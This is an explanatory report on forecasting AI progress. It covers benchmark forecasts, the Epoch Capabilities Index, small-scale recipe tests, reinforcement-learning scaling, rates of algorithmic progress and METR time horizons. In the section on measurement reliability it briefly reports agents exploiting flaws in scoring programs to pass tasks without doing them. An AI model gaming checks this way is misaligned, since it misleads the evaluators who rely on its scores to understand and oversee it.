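The log-odds scale has its own problems for low scores. On a test with 100 questions, going from 2% to 4% means two more correct answers, which could easily be luck. A model that guesses on a four-option test will score about 25%, so the curve has to start there instead of at zero.

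### A forecast for January 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) makes predictions for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The paper first compares six forecasting methods. Two use an S-shaped curve to predict a model's benchmark score directly from its training compute or release date. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score.

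They tried two general measures. One was a single number that summarises a model's results on several benchmarks. The other was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick which of two models' answers they prefer. They fitted the methods to the older models in a set of 38, then tested them by predicting the scores of the newer ones. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

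| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods didn't use compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that a release date reflects both growth in compute and better algorithms. The differences between methods may not mean much, though, because there are few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months.

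They chose the method that uses release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings because both are public for nearly all leading models. They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and for the best publicly reported agents.

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, January 2026 | Best public agent, January 2026 | Expected date of a high score, with 95% interval |
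|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0, the expert baseline, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks are for the best public agents. The paper's introduction gives slightly different SWE-bench figures, 55% and 85%.

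The two SWE-bench forecasts differ because scores depend heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold, but the best public agent using the same model scored 62.2%. The model's training compute and loss were the same in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference from either.

A SWE-bench score, whether high or low, is an imperfect test of the method even now that January 2026 has passed, because wrong or unfair test cases limit how high an agent can score. If a tenth of the tasks had such faults, an agent that solved every task properly would score only 90%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) warns that some benchmarks have high error rates, and one of the two analyses it cites is about SWE-bench Verified.

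They also found signs that the benchmark partly measures specialised training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on it than its results elsewhere would suggest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. So even a correct forecast of a model's SWE-bench score could be a poor guide to its general ability.

Pimpale and colleagues said their forecasts might be too low because they had fitted nearly all of them to models that improved mainly through pre-training. Developers were then just starting to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress did speed up with these models. But faulty test cases hold down SWE-bench scores, so the forecast for that benchmark could be accurate only because two errors cancelled out. The RE-Bench forecast is hard to prove wrong because its interval covers almost eight years.

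### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Individual benchmarks are hard to predict and soon saturate, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues set out the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function σ converts the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula also uses a log-odds scale, since a given increase in C adds a fixed amount to the log-odds on each benchmark.

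A computer estimates all these numbers together from the known scores. This method can compare two models that never took the same test if other models link their tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For the public index, Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results per model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A version of GPT-5 mini that scores about 142 on this index got 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

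One number can summarise many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks on different subjects. The index still misses some differences between models, and it probably gives too much weight to mathematics and reasoning. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

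A more basic objection is that the index's units depend on its formula. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't show that usefulness, or anything else people care about, is growing at a steady rate.

The index also helps show why compute alone is a poor guide to ability. Using three families of Llama models, Ho and colleagues estimated that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability on their original scale, where GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. But better algorithms add about 0.3 a year even if compute doesn't grow. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, although the results from the three families range from no reduction to fiftyfold.

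### Has the index predicted later progress?

The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and even GPT-4's score, from March 2023, has an interval of about 115 to 133. In Epoch AI's separate trends by type of model, reasoning models have raised the record by 14 points a year since September 2024, while models without this kind of reasoning have improved by 6 a year.

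A change of pace is easier to find in past data than to confirm. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold speedup, just under the twofold threshold they had set.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of progress, including the index, and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts, showed no acceleration. The three that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement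 learning. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

Several curves that bend upward predicted nearly as well as the separate lines, so the data don't show how fast future progress will be. Such curves can agree closely over six months, the main period in this test, but differ widely several years ahead.

Ho and colleagues also tested what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024 by extending the existing trend in a straight line. The forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose the worst moment for such a forecast, just as the first reasoning models appeared, so the small error is encouraging.

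The faster trend of 15 points a year, estimated from data up to December 2025, has been accurate so far. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that rate gives about 162.6 for early June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that month, set a record of 162.5, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8. This is a rough check, because it extends the trend by only six months and Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results arrive.

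Interpreting a future score is harder. Ho and colleagues extended their own trend to October 2028 and got a capability score of about 4.4. The gap between that score and GPT-5's is three times the gap between GPT-5's and GPT-4.5's. They acknowledge that it is unclear which tasks a system at that level could do.

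## How do developers learn whether a training recipe will scale?

A training recipe is the full set of choices that go into a model: its data, architecture, optimiser settings and training stages. Scaling laws work as long as the recipe stays the same, but developers change it for almost every new model. They can't afford to try each change at full size, so they test it on small models and estimate whether it would also help a large one.

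For pre-training, developers decide which text to collect, how to filter it and how to mix the sources. They also choose the network's design, how fast it learns and how to divide compute between model size and data. For post-training, they choose example answers for the model to imitate, problems for it to practise on and a rule for rewarding its attempts. Minor technical settings, such as how precisely the computer stores certain numbers, can also have a large effect.

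### What a small experiment measures

To test a change to a recipe, developers train models of several sizes with and without it, keep everything else the same and fit a curve to each set of results. They can then calculate a compute multiplier, which is the compute the old recipe needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new recipe needs. A multiplier of 2 means the change halves the compute needed.

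Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured multipliers for several well-known improvements to the Transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. Most of the multipliers were below 2. The improvements also overlapped, so all the changes together had a multiplier of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older kind of network called an LSTM. A developer who multiplies the gains from many separate tests this way will overestimate their combined benefit.

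Multipliers can also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach one target loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Someone who tested only very small Transformers would have underestimated their advantage at larger scales.

A recipe that has a higher loss than another in small runs can have a lower one in large runs. Suppose recipe A has an avoidable loss (the part above the lowest possible loss) of 1.00 in the smallest run, and every tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 10%. Recipe B starts at 1.15, but each tenfold increase cuts its avoidable loss by 15%. After three tenfold increases, B's avoidable loss is about 0.71 and A's is about 0.73.

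| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Avoidable loss, recipe A | Avoidable loss, recipe B | Compute multiplier of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 7.0 |

A developer who compared the recipes only at 100 times the size of the smallest run would choose A. At 10,000 times, A would need seven times as much compute as B to match its performance. Fitting a curve to each recipe's results at the three smallest sizes would predict that B would overtake A, but only if the measurements were precise, because random differences between runs can hide a difference in slope or create a false one.

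Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* suggests that other advances help only when developers scale them up, and describes improvements that gave little benefit or even did harm in experiments.

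### How often do small runs pick the right data?

Developers usually compare recipes on small models and train only the winner at full size, so they don't find out whether a losing recipe would have done better. This makes it hard to learn how often small tests mislead them. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), avoided this problem by training every candidate at every size. It compared 25 data recipes, which differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates, at 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The team trained each combination from three random starting points, producing 1,050 models in total.

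They then checked, for every pair of data recipes, whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, judging by average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results at 150 million parameters predicted the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the amount of data grew with model size, the 150-million-parameter runs used only about 2% as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter runs.

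That is a useful result for such a small test, but 80% is the success rate for comparing one pair of recipes, not for finding the best of all 25. If a developer made ten independent choices with the same accuracy, all ten would be right only about 11% of the time. The mistakes probably matter less than this suggests, because small tests are most likely to confuse recipes that perform almost equally well.

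Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to results from several small sizes. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the recipes at one size. This is surprising, because a fitted curve can predict that two recipes will swap places at a larger size, which a ranking at one size can't do. The recipes' trends often crossed, but the researchers found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. For some recipes, scores at the largest size varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

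Predictions improved more when the team measured how much probability small models gave to correct answers, instead of how many answers they got right. With just 0.01% of the target compute, the team could then predict the better recipe more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two programming tests that were too hard for the small models to score well on. The new measure didn't help with two mathematics tests, where predictions stayed close to chance.

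The experiment's main limitation is the size of its models. The largest used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while the largest training runs use more than 10²⁶, over 100,000 times as much. The experiment also varied only the data. It shows that small runs can be a good guide when the target is about forty times larger, but no comparable public experiment seems to exist at the scale of a leading model.

### Can developers predict the results of reinforcement learning?

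Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In a typical setup, a model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem. A program checks each final answer and rewards the correct ones, and training makes the model more likely to reason in the ways that led to them. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

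Until recently, there was little public research on how this training scales. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying it, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

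R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A better recipe can raise the ceiling or approach the same ceiling with less compute.

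The researchers tested individual choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then removed its components one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. For the final test, they trained the model for 100,000 GPU-hours and used the first half of the run to predict the second. The curve fitted to the first half levels off at a pass rate of 0.645, and the curve fitted to the whole run levels off at 0.655. The difference is smaller than the 0.02 margin of error they had estimated from three repeated runs.

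The choice of formula mattered a great deal. A power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pre-training loss, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same first half, meaning that with enough compute the model would solve every problem every time.

The test was less demanding than the prediction of GPT-4's loss, which extended a curve by a factor of 10,000. Khatri and colleagues extended theirs by a factor of two, within a single run that had already started. They got similar results with a larger model, extending a curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. The 1,000 test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate mathematics competition rose too, but the researchers didn't try to measure how well the gains carry over to other kinds of work.

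Here too, the option that did better early on sometimes did worse later. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but eventually gave better results, and so did using larger batches of problems. The benefit of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. Storing certain numbers more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version, but it made little difference when the same model was trained with ScaleRL. Some recipes couldn't be scaled at all, and the team's original one became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

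### Does reinforcement learning give poor returns?

Even if the results of reinforcement learning are predictable, they may not justify the compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently and that the gains requiring little compute are nearly over.

Ord's evidence comes from charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model, o1. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use a hundred times as much compute while answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. The gain from training is about half as large, so Ord concludes that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from answering. This estimate fits a later chart, in which 10,000 times as much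 training took OpenAI's models from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. Other researchers have estimated that getting the same benefit from compute at answering time takes roughly 1,000 times as much of it. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as answering-time compute, matching one such jump would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord calls this an educated guess, and each step in the calculation adds uncertainty.

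Reinforcement learning was still good value at first because companies had done so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total training bill by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic weren't far behind. He thought that after perhaps one more tenfold increase, most progress from extra compute would have to come from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

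The results from Khatri and colleagues suggest a reply to Ord, although they didn't write their paper as one. Ord's slope describes how one company's recipe performed on one benchmark, and a better recipe can have a steeper curve or a higher ceiling. A better base model also helps. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pre-training and reinforcement learning therefore seem to strengthen each other, so treating them as separate routes to the same gain may make reinforcement learning look worse than it is.

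The same results also support part of Ord's case. With a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, the pass rate levels off at a ceiling, however much compute is added. His point about cost is also hard to dispute, since nobody can afford another millionfold increase in compute, whatever the returns. His inference from these points to slow progress is weaker, because developers can keep changing the recipe.

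### Did reasoning training hit its limit in 2026?

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI made a similar forecast. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* notes that OpenAI's o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute, which probably refers to compute for reasoning training. If compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest total training budgets, perhaps within a year. It could then grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year, and Josh You thought progress in reasoning models might slow as well. TechRepublic's headline presented this possible slowdown as definite: *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025).

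The compute part of the forecast looks plausible but is hard to check. The Grok 4 chart, published two months later, suggests that one company reached the limit even sooner than You expected. The leading companies don't seem to have published comparable figures for 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, close to the rate he predicted. But those figures cover all uses of compute, including serving customers, so they don't show how much went into reasoning training.

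The possible slowdown hadn't appeared by June 2026, 13 months after the forecast, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising at about its earlier rate. Josh You had allowed for this, saying that better data or algorithms might keep reasoning models improving after compute growth slowed. The result also counts against anyone who took Ord's argument to mean that overall progress would soon slow, though Ord himself expected one more jump and further gains from longer thinking. A forecaster can be right about a limit on one input and still be wrong about the output if developers find another way to improve the output.

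### How fast do recipes improve?

Researchers usually measure this kind of improvement, called algorithmic progress, by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same level of ability. The name is slightly misleading because the estimates also include better data. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

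| Estimate | What falls by this factor each year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 times | Pre-training compute needed for a given performance, 2012 to 2023 | 1.5 to 64 times |
| About 6 times | Training compute needed for a given capability score, judged from leading models | 1 to 50 times |
| 16 to 60 times | Least training compute that any model has needed for a given benchmark score, 2023 to 2025 | 2 to 200 times |

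The lowest estimate comes from a 2024 study of pre-training and leaves out post-training, so it misses the gains from reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that o1 did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, without much more training compute.

The middle estimate comes from the three families of Llama models that Ho and colleagues used to measure the effect of extra compute. They subtracted this effect from the progress of leading models and attributed the rest to better recipes. Two of the families imply that the compute needed falls four- or fivefold a year. The third implies a twentyfold fall, because extra compute helped those models less, leaving more progress to attribute to better recipes.

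The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. For each of several benchmark scores, it tracks the least compute any model has needed so far to reach that score. That amount fell 16-fold a year for the median score and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

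Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that two unusually inefficient models caused the high figures. The author recalculated without them and got 16 and 44, and Shah accepted that he had been wrong about this. He still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much (see the discussion under the full post), but he agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress. His own forecast for the following year implied a roughly 13-fold fall.

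MIRI's figure measures catching up, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Once someone has trained a large model, another developer can train a smaller one on its outputs, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

This matters when forecasters calculate effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the gain from better recipes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. With a threefold gain from better recipes, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and with a sixfold gain it grows 30-fold. The 60-fold gain applies to models that are catching up, so using it for the leading models would wrongly give 300-fold growth.

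Even the lower figures may count some progress twice. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. These were the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the better balance between model size and data that Chinchilla introduced. Both help more at larger scales, so the measured gain can keep growing for years after the discovery because developers use more compute. If that is right, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and forecasters shouldn't treat the two as independent.

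The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. Epoch AI thinks better data also explains much of the progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Its author's best guess is that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. A forecast that assumes a single rate is therefore much less certain than it looks.

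### What companies don't publish

Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for each stage of training. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to work out the scale from how the charts looked. Without these figures, outsiders can't reliably measure how fast post-training is improving. Anthropic has informally estimated threefold a year, but Epoch AI notes that the company gave no reasoning.

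Estimates of how much developers spend on reinforcement learning are uncertain even for DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has disclosed more than most. Epoch AI put reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 model at about 20% of the cost of pre-training, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related but not identical model.

Outsiders also don't know how many experiments fail before a recipe works, or how much those experiments cost. Epoch AI says the total cost of developing a reasoning model could be far higher than the cost of the final run. Companies don't usually publish their training problems or the multipliers from their internal tests, so it is difficult to tell whether a new model improved because of a better recipe or more compute. Forecasters need to know which, because money and chips limit compute more directly than they limit new ideas.

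## How far ahead can a measured trend be extended?

Outsiders rarely know what went into a new model, so many forecasters extend a trend in the results rather than the inputs. They plot past measurements on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, and continue the line. Their likely error depends on how far ahead they look and how much data they have, and it can be estimated from older technologies.

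### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used historical data on 53 technologies, whose costs tend to fall exponentially, each at its own rate. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random surprise. Each surprise has a lasting effect, so one bad year leaves all later costs higher than they would otherwise have been.

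Nobody knows the true drift, so a forecaster has to estimate it from past changes. With m past yearly changes and a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future surprises. Each year adds one, but some cancel out, so their typical total grows with the square root of τ. The second term comes from error in the estimated drift. More data reduces this error, but whatever remains repeats every year, so its total grows in proportion to τ. The two terms are equal when the forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, and beyond that point the second is larger.

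The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's typical surprise.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility and how far ahead each forecast was, the errors for different technologies followed the same distribution. Someone forecasting a new technology can therefore use that distribution to decide how wide a range to give.

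A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), made forecasts from only five observations. With so few, the estimate of volatility is also unreliable, and the expected squared error doubles. The study also tried Wright's law, under which costs fall with total production instead of with time. In the vast majority of cases, both methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

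METR's time-horizon data start in 2019, but many forecasters use only the models released since 2024 because growth has been faster since then. In early 2026, that gave them about two years of data instead of seven. For a forecast four years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of 3.5 with the short record and 2.5 with the long one. The smaller error depends on the formula's assumption that the drift never changes. If growth really did speed up in 2024, the earlier data would give the forecaster the wrong slope.

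### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR first had people with relevant expertise attempt a set of software and reasoning tasks and recorded how long they took. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the set ranged from 66 single-step tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

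probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function that Epoch AI's index also uses. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR then plots the horizons of the record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

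A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours, because it may finish such tasks much faster than a person would.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. The 99% figure relies heavily on the shape of the curve, but it shows why someone who needs reliable work shouldn't plan around the 50% horizon.

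### Which doubling time?

METR first estimated, from models released between 2019 and 2024, that time horizons doubled about every seven months. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) added longer tasks, re-estimated 14 models and found faster recent growth. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited this update in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as one reason for shortening their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months. On 20 November, METR published results from a newer set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time in those results at roughly 3.6 months.

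| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models from 2019 to 2024 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Lifland's judgement, April 2026 | 4.5 months | 6 times |
| Kokotajlo's judgement, April 2026 | 4 months | 8 times |
| Faisal, on METR's November 2026 results | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

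The second and third rows come from the same update. Moving the start of the data from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by about a third and more than doubles the growth expected in a year. A forecaster who quotes only the 89-day figure has chosen the fastest trend, which is also the one based on the shortest period of data.

Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so in spring 2026 the apparent acceleration of the previous few months could have been a statistical artefact. The November figure makes a return to seven-month doubling look less likely.

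Other writers accepted the speed-up but expected it to end. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. Ord and Josh You had made a similar argument about reasoning models. METR's November figure also works out to about tenfold a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then, though the period covered by the post's prediction has another year left.

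Marcus objects more broadly, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that very few exponential processes continue indefinitely. A baby that doubles in weight in its first four months, for example, does not keep growing at that rate through childhood. This is a good reason to distrust very long extrapolations, but a forecaster can't use it to predict when growth will stop. By Lee's figures, horizons went from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is more than ten doublings, and four more would take them past a month of work.

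### A worked projection

A working month is about 167 hours. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, so a month is 167/12 = 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings. The middle column below shows when the trend would reach a one-month horizon at three speeds. The outer columns start from the ends of METR's 95% interval, 5.3 and 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

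| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | April 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 4 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
| 7 months | Around the end of 2028 | April 2028 | November 2026 |

Uncertainty about the starting point matters here about as much as the choice of slope. With a doubling time of four months, the interval for one model's starting point spreads the projected date over 15 months. With a starting point of 12 hours, the choice between doubling times of 89 days and seven months also shifts the date by 15 months.

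There is already some evidence about which cells are wrong. According to Faisal, METR's November results show that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, task length grew from 12 hours to 40 in about seven months, counting to Astra's release in September. Doubling every seven months would have given 24 hours by then, doubling every four months 40 hours, and doubling every 89 days 62 hours. The four-month pace fits best, and the 66-hour starting point now looks much too high. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between and "about a work week" is imprecise.

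Cotra's forecast is another test of the slower trend. In January 2026, she calculated that the 2019 to 2025 pace would bring the record to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Models reached a work week, near that 80th percentile, months before the year ended.

These dates are all for 50% success, which is too low for reliable work. If the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons stays as wide as it was for GPT-5, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success about 2.5 doublings later, or another ten months at the four-month pace.

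### How reliable are the measurements?

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't, and by 2026 it was running out of tasks that were too hard. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in a progress report METR (2026) called even the larger set nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

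Cotra adds that METR often had to guess how long people would take to complete long tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of human testers.

A uniform error in the human times would shift the projected date but not change the doubling time. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the projected date moves only one doubling time later. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between long and short tasks, which is quite possible because METR more often has to guess the times for long tasks.

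METR (2026) reports that the error bars on its horizon estimates have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and that they widened as models approached the limit of the tasks. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling error that had inflated recent horizons, which lowered some of them by 20%. That is about a third of a doubling, and it moves a projected date by around six weeks if horizons double every four months.

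Cheating is another source of error, because an agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring program to pass a task without really doing it. METR changed or removed some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 because they made this easy. Cheating has the greatest effect among the longest tasks, where each one counts for a lot. If METR decided that a model had cheated on one of the five longest, the model's success rate on that group would fall by 20 percentage points. Metavert says that researchers found cases of the opposite error in January 2026, where agents lost credit even though they had followed the instructions.

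Even a perfect measurement of time horizons would cover only certain kinds of work. METR says that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Epoch AI asks why models with hour-long horizons haven't automated more work, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. Part of the answer is that those horizons were measured on other kinds of tasks.

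METR's original tasks are also unusually tidy. A computer can score them automatically, and they don't require working with anyone else. METR rated how messy they were on a 16-point scale, on which writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Second Thoughts reports that the tasks in the two harder collections averaged 3.2 and that none scored above 8. METR found similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, but this comparison couldn't include very messy work.

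### What METR's newer tests add

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new set has much longer tasks, which partly addresses the saturation problem, and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that models did much worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

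Models improved on these tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But two verbal ratings aren't enough to establish a trend that can be extended. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

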